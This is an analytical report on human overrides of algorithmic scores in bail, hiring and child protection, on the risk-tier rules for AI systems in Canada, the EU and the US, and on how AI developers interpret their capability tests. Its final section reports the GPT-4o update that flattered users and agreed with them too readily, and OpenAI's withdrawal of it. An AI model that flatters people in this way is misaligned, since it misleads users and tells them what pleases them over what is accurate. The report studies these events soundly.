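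Judges agreed with the tool about 6 percentage points more often when they could see its recommendation, but their decisions were no more accurate. Seeing it did not measurably change how often they set bail for someone who would not have been arrested again, or released someone who was. Judges went against the tool in roughly 30% of cases, mostly to be more lenient, and the trial found no sign that seeing the recommendation helped them choose those cases better.

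Following the tool every time would not have improved decisions either, because it would have led to more unnecessary bail. Judges acting alone did better than the tool if an unnecessary bail order counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. If it counts for less, the data can't settle which was better. The researchers also tested the language model Llama 3. Like the tool, it was harsher than the judges, but it is now an old model and received only the facts that the tool used.

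The Wisconsin trial and the study by Angelova and colleagues made different comparisons, though their results seem to conflict. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the score ranked people. The Wisconsin trial tested the tool's actual recommendations, which also depended on its cut-off. A tool can rank people better than a judge does and still make more errors if its cut-off is too strict.

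Suppose that 25 of 100 defendants would have a new arrest if released without bail:

| Who decides | Bail orders | Unnecessary bail | Released with a new arrest | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool at its own cut-off | 40 | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Judge | 20 | 13 | 18 | 31 |
| Tool, limited to the 20 highest scores | 20 | 11 | 16 | 27 |

The judge makes fewer errors than the tool does at its current cut-off, but more than the tool would make if it recommended bail for only as many people as the judge does. In that situation, the court should move the cut-off before deciding how much discretion judges need. The trial doesn't show that this happened in Dane County, but it is one way both studies could be right.

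The local cut-off also affects how often people override and in which direction. The assessment scores defendants the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, judges were mostly more lenient than the tool, while in a similar trial in Utah they were much harsher. Based on figures that Imai and colleagues published, when the tool recommended release without bail, Utah judges who saw the recommendation still set bail about 72% of the time, compared with about 80% for judges who did not see it.

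The Utah judges may have recognised some risk that was not reflected in the tool's recommendation. When the tool recommended release and the judge saw that advice, 14.8% of defendants for whom the judge set bail had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 11.8% of those released. But the judges may have set bail for the defendants with higher scores within that group, and bail itself can change what a defendant does next.

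### Managers and a hiring test

Hiring managers face the same selective labels problem as lenders. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that began testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. According to an early abstract, the firms introduced the test at 131 locations at different times, and it lengthened the average worker's stay by about 15%. Managers could still hire a low-rated applicant over a high-rated one.

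Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who appeared to overrule a hiring test more often made worse hires on average. This is the opposite of what we would expect if managers overruled the test because they knew something useful about applicants.

The test rated applicants by colour, with green better than yellow. Recruiters sometimes chose a yellow applicant over available green ones, then hired those green applicants later for other openings. This made it possible to compare how long the two groups stayed, although such data are usually missing for applicants who were passed over. The trade publication Carrier Management (2015) reported that the green applicants stayed about 8% longer. The typical job lasted about three months, so the difference was roughly a week. That is small for one worker but could matter to a firm that hires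 tens of thousands.

The green applicants who were still available later may not have been typical. They may have been unusually keen on the job, which would make them stay longer, or other employers may have turned them down. Employers also care about more than length of stay, and a manager might knowingly choose someone likely to leave sooner but work harder.

As with the judges, an average across managers can hide good overrides. A manager who overruled the test only when an applicant's file contained an obvious mistake would have a low override rate, so her good results would count in the study as evidence for following the test.

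### The average across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI systems did alone and together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of them resemble decisions about whether to override.

The researchers measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average results by the typical spread of individual results. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The second comparison is slightly unfair to people with AI, because the better performer is chosen after the results are known and may have done better partly by luck.

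The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI alone beat people, adding people made the results worse (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
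| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That would explain why most judges got worse results by overriding a good score. But someone who looks at the same photograph as the AI has no extra information, such as a borrower's phone call or a bankruptcy last week, so these experiments are weaker evidence about overrides based on new facts.

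The pattern persists with newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, with few checks by people. Their October 2026 run covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. The analysis excludes simple predictive models, so it does not directly test scorecards like those that banks and courts use.

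Lack of practice may explain some of the poor results. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants received feedback, meaning they learned the right answer after each case. When participants saw explanations of the AI's output but got no feedback, the person and the AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they seemed to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.30), though the data are also consistent with no benefit.

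None of those experiments assigned feedback at random, so something else about them may explain the difference. If feedback does help, loan officers and judges are badly placed to benefit from it, because they learn the outcomes of their decisions late or not at all.

### Call workers and a broken score

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving risk scores to the child protection hotline workers who decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. A tool calculates each score, from 1 to 20, using government records on the family. If the predicted risk that the child will have to leave home is high enough, the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

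The county later discovered that a fault had made the software read some facts in the records as zero, so workers had seen some wrong scores, though most were correct or close. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. The fault provided unusual evidence because researchers could not ethically have shown staff false scores for real children.

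Workers paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but afterwards they chose more of the high-scoring ones. Of the reports whose correct scores qualified them for the supervisor rule, workers investigated 58% before the tool and 71% after.

Yet workers often overrode scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. The social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others. In these cases, tightening overrides appear to have directed help to families who needed it.

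Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. At most score levels, they investigated those reports about as often as reports with correct scores. They investigated less often only at the top of the scale. When the screen wrongly showed that a report fell under the supervisor rule, they investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all reports shown that way.

The effort of getting a supervisor's approval may explain some of this difference. Staff may also fear missing a child in danger more than they fear an unnecessary visit. When a score is too low because the software missed a family's history, a worker can easily question it by looking up that history. To question a score that is too high, she has to be confident that nothing serious is wrong.

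Whether people resist an error can depend on its direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that contained clerical mistakes. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and to discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

One weakness of the child protection results is that the researchers recalculated the correct scores later, when some records had changed for reasons unrelated to the fault. For example, staff may have identified a different adult as the abuser. If an investigation produced that information and raised the recalculated score, workers would seem to have foreseen a risk that they discovered only by investigating. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected scores much less than the fault did. The same agency also decides whether to open a case, so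 an opened case is not independent proof that a child was at risk.

### Overruling a sound score and catching a broken one

The call workers may never have realised that the software was faulty. They only had to read the family's records, listen to the caller and give both some weight. When the software missed a family's history, the worker knew a decisive fact that the score left out, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. Most bail judges had no such advantage, because the score already used the most informative facts in the file correctly.

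This means that a backtest from a period when the score worked well can't show how useful staff would be if it failed. Suppose an agency's overrides add 20 wrong decisions in a normal month. In a month with a software fault, they prevent 100. If *q* is the share of months with a fault, overrides reduce errors overall when

100 × *q* > 20 × (1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is above one-sixth, or about two months a year. If faults are rarer than that, the agency would make fewer errors by following the score and accepting the occasional bad month, unless errors during a fault are much more serious. It could also do better than either policy by checking the software's inputs automatically and letting staff override when the score conflicts with a fact they can verify.

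Staff also need to keep the skills and information that let them notice a bad score. The Allegheny workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they could still see the original records. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people who started work after the tool arrived would do as well. They add that showing workers the facts behind each score could have exposed the fault or discouraged workers from checking the records themselves.

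Human review gave much less protection in one case where a tool's recommendations changed for everyone at once. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a law article on government detention, describes officers whose tool stopped recommending release in June 2017. Recommendations to detain became much more common, but officers became only slightly more likely to override them. Supervisors then offset some of the extra overrides by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release. The officers may have taken the change as a new instruction from above, which a wrong score for one family in Allegheny County would not have suggested.

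## Overriding the risk tier of an AI system in law and government

Governments now use lists, questionnaires and numerical thresholds to put AI systems in risk tiers, each with its own safeguards, such as testing, human review or a way to appeal. Any of these methods will put some systems in the wrong tier, so Canada, the European Union and the US federal government all give people some way to change the result. In the table, a provider is the company that puts a system on the market.

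| Rule | How the result can change | Direction | Who decides | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian questionnaire | New assessment with updated facts | Either | Government department | Department publishes the results |
| EU list of high-risk uses | Provider claims an exception | Loosening | Provider | On file, for authorities that ask |
| EU computing threshold | Developer argues that a model above it is safe enough | Loosening | European Commission | Developer must support its case |
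| EU computing threshold | Commission designates a model below it | Tightening | European Commission | Criteria set by law |
| US list of presumed high-impact uses | Agency decides that a use doesn't fit the definition | Loosening | Agency official | In writing |
| US minimum safeguards | Agency waives one or more | Loosening | Agency's chief AI officer | In writing, with a public summary |

### Points and levels in Canada

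A Canadian federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses software to make an administrative decision, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* extends this duty to software that only helps an official decide.

The assessment is a questionnaire. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which the government last updated in May 2026, 65 questions add points for risk and 41 add points for measures that reduce it. The risk questions fall into six areas. Suppose a department wants software to sort benefit claims and gives these answers:

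| Area | Maximum points | Invented system |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 10 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 6 |
| Impact on people | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 55 | 25 |
| Total | 169 | 90 |

The system scored 90 of 169 points, or 53%, which places it at Level III, "high impact". Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II 26% to 50%, Level III 51% to 75%, and Level IV anything higher.

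The department can lower the score by showing that it manages the risks well. If it earns at least 80% of the 77 points available for mitigation, the formula takes 15% off the risk score. With 62 mitigation points, the system's score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to Level II. With 61, it gets no reduction and stays at Level III, so a single point for something like an extra consultation can decide the tier.

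A system's tier can also fall because the instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. If the department in the example didn't know the answers to risk questions that account for 6 of its 90 points, its score would fall to 84, or just under 50%, and the system would move to Level II without any evidence that it was safer.

Nobody can override the level. A department that disagrees with it has to complete a new assessment with updated information, and adopting the safeguards a level requires does not lower it. People can therefore exercise judgement only in how they answer the assessment's questions. A count of overrides would not show any leniency in those answers, just as it would not at the large European bank that Filomeni and colleagues studied.

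Departments must complete the questionnaire at the design stage and again before the system goes into use, publish the final results, and keep them up to date. The Secretariat oversees compliance, and departments should be ready to provide evidence for their answers.

The strictness of outside review depends on the system's assigned risk level. In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a tool that helps process unemployment insurance claims scored 30 risk points under an older version of the questionnaire. That put it at Level I, where the directive required no peer review and no notice to the people affected. The score may well have been right, but a department that scores a system too low can also avoid the review most likely to catch the mistake.

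The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the team in charge of the assessment calls it "a work in progress" and has revised its questions and formula. A system's level may therefore change between versions of the assessment even if the system and its risks stay the same.

### Exceptions to the EU's list of high-risk uses

Annex III of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, lists uses that the Act treats as high-risk, including hiring, policing, border control and judging whether a person is creditworthy. The Act also treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of certain products that need an outside safety check. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight.

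A provider can claim an exception for a listed use if its system poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out four conditions, any one of which is enough. In lending, these programs might qualify:

- One that sorts incoming loan documents by type, which is a narrow procedural task.
- One that improves the wording of a decision an officer has already written.
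- One that flags decisions that depart from an officer's usual pattern, so that a person can review them.
- One that translates an applicant's documents before an officer assesses them, which is a preparatory task.

A system cannot qualify for an exception if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates them using their personal data. An AI system that predicts whether an individual will repay a loan therefore stays high-risk, even if its provider disagrees.

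Strictly speaking, a provider that correctly claims one of these exceptions is following the rule, not overriding it, because the law provides for them. A loan officer does the same when refusing a high-scoring applicant under a written policy on bankruptcy. But the conditions for the exceptions leave room for judgement, and the provider applies them to its own product without needing anyone's approval, as if loan applicants could decide whether a bank's cut-off applied to them.

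The provider must still document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to a national authority if asked.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept these duties but shortened the database entry. Under the earlier wording, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, the provider had to briefly summarize its grounds for the exception and list the countries where the system was available. The current text, on the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page, drops both requirements, but the provider must still name the condition it relies on. An outsider can therefore learn from the entry that a company considers its hiring software a "narrow procedural task", but not why.

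The missing summary matters because the later check happens only if someone becomes suspicious. According to the European Commission's *Article 80* summary, a national authority can evaluate a system that its provider has classified as not high-risk and reclassify it as high-risk. The provider must then comply with the high-risk rules or face fines. With less information in the database, authorities will have to request more assessments to find the doubtful ones. They would also need to check a random sample to learn how often exceptions are wrong overall, because investigating only suspicious cases won't show this.

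The Commission can also change the four conditions. It can add one if there is reliable evidence that some listed systems are harmless, and it must delete one if the evidence shows that this is necessary to protect people.

These exceptions have no track record yet. The 2026 regulation postponed the classification rules for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so no provider has had to claim one. Many older systems will never need an exception, because the high-risk rules generally won't apply to a system on the market before that date unless its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

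The regulation also narrowed the rule for products, so an AI system used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This resembles a bank changing its scorecard, because it moves some systems to a lower tier without anyone claiming an exception. A fall in the number of high-risk products after the change would therefore not show that the products had become safer.

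### The EU's computing threshold

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Act treats models with these capabilities as posing systemic risk and gives their developers extra duties, including testing the models for serious risks and reporting serious incidents.

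A common estimate of training compute is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable values in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations and fall below the threshold. Doubling the number of parameters would bring it to 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it.

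Like a credit score, this number is a proxy for risk. It measures how much computing went into a model, but the risk depends on what the model can do and how people use it. A developer with better training methods might build a dangerous model below the threshold, and another might exceed it with a model that has narrow abilities. The Act therefore allows overrides in both directions.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. To lower the model's risk tier, the developer must then persuade the Commission that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model keeps its classification.

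The Commission can move a model that falls below the threshold into the stricter tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must consider criteria such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. After six months, a developer with new and objective reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider.

This arrangement resembles a bank's more closely than the exceptions for listed uses do, because the developer makes its case and the Commission decides, as when a loan officer proposes an override to headquarters. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but does not require it to publish developers' arguments for leaving that category. Outsiders may therefore struggle to judge whether the Commission applies the same standard to each developer.

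The 2026 regulation did not change the articles on the threshold, rebuttals and designations. The Commission can still revise the threshold (European Commission, 2025). If it repeatedly had to designate models below the threshold, revising the threshold would probably make more sense than overriding it each time.

### Determinations and waivers in US agencies

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies. In April 2025 it issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum known as M-25-21, which requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. These include testing before use, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, staff training and a way for people to appeal.

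Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, among other things. Uses presumed to meet this definition include critical infrastructure, medical devices and biometric identification, according to FedScoop, a news site about government technology. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from OPM, the government's personnel office, adds hiring, promotion and dismissal of federal staff.

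An agency can avoid the safeguards in two ways. First, an official can determine in writing that a presumed use doesn't fit the definition. The agency must track these determinations. Second, the agency's chief AI officer can waive particular safeguards for a system. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires a written risk assessment for each waiver, showing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons. Even if the agency may keep the system itself secret, it must publish how many safeguards it waived.

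The first method is common. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online register built from OMB's data, covers 3,611 AI uses that agencies reported for 2025. Agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact and another 110 "presumed high-impact" but not high-impact. To calculate an override rate as a bank would, we divide the 110 by all uses presumed high-impact. There are at most 555 of these, the total for both labels, because some of the 445 may have met the definition without being on the presumed list. Agencies therefore set the presumption aside at least 19.8% of the time.

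That rate doesn't show that officials were too lenient, because a presumption that covers whole categories will include some minor uses, such as software that schedules maintenance for medical equipment. To find out whether officials were right, someone would have to examine the 110 determinations or see what happened to the people affected. AI Analytics says its register contains agencies' own descriptions of their systems and is not an audit.

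Waivers seem to be much rarer. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* covers what agencies had done by 3 April 2026, the deadline for applying the safeguards to high-impact systems or ceasing to use them. Most agencies did not mention waivers. The only waiver in use that FedScoop describes was for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which the Department of Energy had exempted from independent review. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver.

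Several agencies changed a system's status instead. The Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records management system as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did the same for two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which were its only high-impact uses already in operation. The Department of Veterans Affairs moved four uses from "deployed" to "pre-deployment" or "retired", which also exempted them.

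Many of these changes may have been correct. An office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights, and retiring a system that lacks safeguards is an intended result of the memorandum. But the timing of the changes is a reason to examine them closely. A waiver removes only the safeguards it names and must be reported to OMB, while relabeling a system can remove all of them. An official who wants to avoid the safeguards therefore has more to gain from relabeling.

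### Monitoring after a system moves to a lower tier

An AI system that moves to a lower risk tier still goes into use, so its owner could record its mistakes and compare them with those of other systems, as a bank can with loans it approves below the cut-off score. But in the US and the EU, owners of lower-tier systems are exempt from much of the duty to do this.

M-25-21 requires US agencies to apply safeguards to high-impact AI, including ongoing monitoring. The monitoring requirement no longer applies once an official decides that a use is not high-impact. Similarly, the AI Act requires a provider to have a plan for monitoring a system after sale only if the system is high-risk. Banks that use internal ratings, by contrast, must track their overrides separately.

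Suppose an agency has 20 high-impact systems and decides that another 10 are not high-impact, although the memorandum presumes they are. If it monitors only the 20 and finds 15 serious errors, it will have no errors on record for the other 10. A manager might take this as proof that the determinations were right, even though nobody checked those 10 systems for errors. The agency could avoid this mistake by monitoring all 30 in the same way, at least for a while.

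A US waiver leaves more evidence unless it covers monitoring. An agency that waives independent review, for example, must still monitor the system's performance. Canada's approach is better suited to a backtest because departments must test their systems and monitor outcomes at every level. If Level I systems caused as much harm as Level III systems, that would suggest that the questionnaire, or the people answering it, had underestimated the risk of the Level I systems.

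### How consistently people classify systems

The best way to test consistency would be to give several people the same description of an AI system and compare the tiers they choose. In Canada, two assessors could put a system at different levels even if their scores differed by less than 4% of the maximum, for example if one gave it 82 risk points and the other gave it 88.

The US inventory provides only indirect evidence, because each agency classifies its own systems. AI Analytics' figures show how much the results differ:

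| Agency | AI uses reported | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

Much of this variation reflects what the agencies do. Few people's rights depend on NASA's software, while Veterans Affairs runs hospitals. The gap between Veterans Affairs and Health and Human Services is harder to explain. In *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, counted 166 uses related to health and medical services at Veterans Affairs and 89 at Health and Human Services. Even if Health and Human Services mostly funds research and regulates, its two high-impact uses out of 447 are strikingly few. The two departments may be interpreting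 the definition differently.

Agencies also use different procedures. According to FedScoop, the Department of Labor has a form for assessing impact, Homeland Security has its own risk framework, and Energy has set up a working group on high-impact AI. These differences could lead agencies to assign different tiers to similar systems, but they don't prove that agencies have done so.

Brookings also compared how agencies classified more than 1,000 AI uses that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the 207 that agencies had placed in the higher-risk category in 2024, 175 (85%) were still there in 2025 and 32 had moved down. Of the uses outside that category in 2024, 8 (about 1%) had moved up. The downgrades included nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, among them tools for sorting threats reported to FBI field offices.

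This comparison doesn't isolate human judgement, because the rule had changed. In 2024 a use belonged in the higher category if it would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. In 2025 it had to meet the stricter test of being "the principal basis" for one. An FBI tool that helps staff decide which threat to look at first could easily meet the old definition but not the new one. Agencies gave this kind of reason for more than half of the downgrades. Officials may also have copied some labels from the previous year without reassessing the systems, which would make the agreement weaker evidence.

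The EU is trying to make classification more uniform before its rules apply. The AI Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not release its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) until 19 May. Companies and others could comment until 23 July. The examples should help providers classify systems that closely resemble them, but providers will still have to use judgement on the rest, and they have a financial reason to prefer the lower tier.

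Agencies can also make errors before anyone assigns a tier, when they decide what counts as AI. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined 20 agencies' AI inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. The audit predates M-25-21, so it did not test the memorandum's determinations or waivers. But an agency that mistakenly leaves a system out of its inventory may never consider whether the system is high-impact, and a count of overrides would not include that system.

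## Overriding evaluation results and capability thresholds at AI developers

Governments usually set an AI system's risk tier by what people use it for, while the leading AI developers' own rules depend on what a model can do. These developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and apply stronger safeguards if a model reaches a stated level. Each developer writes its own rules, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean, so it has a lot of room for judgement.

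### From test results to a decision

OpenAI tracks three areas of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model at the High level could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create new ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it.

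Most of the tests have an "indicative threshold", often the score that would place a person in the top fifth of experts. A score above it is evidence that the model has reached a capability threshold, but people still make the decision. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

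OpenAI publishes a system card with each major release, describing the model's test results and safeguards. The safeguards section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises a longer internal report, which informed both the group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. Readers cannot tell from that description whether the decision matched the recommendation, whereas a bank's override code records that someone departed from the score.

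Since May 2026, OpenAI has had a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with laws such as the EU's AI Act. It uses legal computing thresholds like the EU's, which the Preparedness Framework does not depend on.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has changed its approach more. The first version of its policy, from 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each required, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under the versions in force in 2025, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether a model had reached a threshold.

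Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, moved away from the commitment to pause and relied more on regular Risk Reports. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these reports are due every three to six months, give a full account of the company's risks, and review past decisions. These reviews could serve as a backtest if they compared what Anthropic expected of each model with what it learned later.

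The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect in July. It has sections on how to choose outside reviewers of the Risk Reports, what access they get and what their reviews should contain. Since April, Anthropic has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. The trust can therefore have a judgement checked, but this power does not let it reverse the decision.

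The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for dangerous abilities. Its tests have alert thresholds meant to give a warning before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches that level, Google DeepMind must write and review a safety case before releasing the model. A safety case is a detailed argument that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. An alert gives staff time to investigate, but they have to judge how much danger it indicates.

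### Overruling a result or filling a gap

A developer overrules a result when a test result is clear under a rule set in advance and the developer does something else. It fills a gap when testing is inconclusive, for example because a score is too close to the threshold, different tests have conflicting results, a test has become too easy to distinguish between models, or no test exists for the danger in question.

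Suppose a developer's rule requires stronger safeguards if a model scores 50% or more on a test with a margin of error of 5 points. If a model scores 70% and the developer releases it without the safeguards, the developer has overruled the result. If a model scores 48%, the threshold is within the margin of error, so either decision requires judgement. Banks similarly rely on judgement when they send applicants with scores near the cut-off to an analyst.

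A developer that overrules a clear result needs a reason to think the test or the rule is wrong, and we can ask whether that reason was good. If it uses judgement where tests give no result, even a good decision is no evidence that people do better than tests, because there is nothing to compare it with. But a company that dislikes a result could create such a gap by retiring the test and relying on judgement, and nobody would then count its decision as an override.

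In the cases below, developers mostly decided questions that their rules left open. None of them openly released a model that had failed a test the developer's own rules made binding. These cases don't rule out such releases, because developers mostly choose what to publish.

| Case | Test results | Decision | Direction | Can the outcome be known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good, but no test for flattery | Release, despite some testers' misgivings | None: OpenAI followed the metrics | Yes, OpenAI withdrew it within days |
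| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out a dangerous level of ability | Apply stronger safeguards | Tightening | Partly |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No definitive evidence of High ability in biology | Treat as High | Tightening | Partly |
| GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity, August 2026 | Strong but preliminary | Treat as possibly Critical | Tightening | Partly, since later tests supported the decision |
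| GPT-6 Astra, biology, September 2026 | Three of four tests above the threshold | Treat as High | Tightening, if anything | Partly |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Worse than its predecessor on two alignment tests | Cancel the release | None: OpenAI apparently followed the tests | No |

### Good metrics and uneasy testers

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

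The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. The company relied on the good results over the testers' impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said that in future it would block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour, even if the metrics looked good.

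The testers proposed a tightening override, and OpenAI turned it down. Their impressions were soft information about something the tests didn't measure. Because the release went ahead, everyone could see the result. If OpenAI had followed the testers' advice, it might never have learned how users would react, and the testers might have seemed overcautious.

We can't tell from one case how much weight such misgivings deserve. The public heard about these testers because the update went wrong, and we don't know how often testers have had doubts about updates that turned out fine. Suppose a company makes 50 updates, of which 5 are harmful, and its testers object to 4 of the harmful ones and 12 of the harmless ones. If the company held back all 16, it would avoid 4 harmful releases but needlessly delay 12 harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if a harmful release does more than three times as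 much damage as a needless delay. A developer that kept a record of testers' objections, including those it rejected, could replace these invented numbers with real ones.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, using its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. These included stronger protection against theft of the model and measures to stop people using it to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had reached the threshold that required these safeguards. However, its tests had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model and could not do so for Claude Opus 4. In one trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with help from Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet.

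OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry and applied the corresponding safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Whether such a decision counts as an override depends on what the developer has to show. If a rule requires safeguards unless the developer can show that a model is below the threshold, applying them under uncertainty follows the rule. If it requires safeguards only once the developer has shown that the model is above the threshold, applying them earlier is a tightening override. Anthropic's policy at the time was closer to the first kind, because it required the company to rule out the dangerous level of ability and expressly allowed a higher standard of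 protection in doubtful cases.

Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that by December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk. OpenAI had turned a precaution it once chose for one system into a general assumption, much as a bank may build a recurring override into its scorecard.

Outsiders can learn more about these decisions than about a loan that a bank refused, because the models went into use. But if nobody uses Claude Opus 4 to make a weapon, the safeguards may have prevented it or the model may never have been capable of it. Similarly, when a customer pays on time after a bank cuts her credit line, the bank can't tell whether the cut prevented a default. A developer can still check whether it was right about the model's ability by running a larger trial or a better test, without waiting for a disaster.

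### The first Critical rating

In 2026, OpenAI made and then checked a judgement of this kind within a month, about an unreleased model called Astra that later became GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments.

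A model reaches that level if it can find unknown security flaws and develop working attacks on many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

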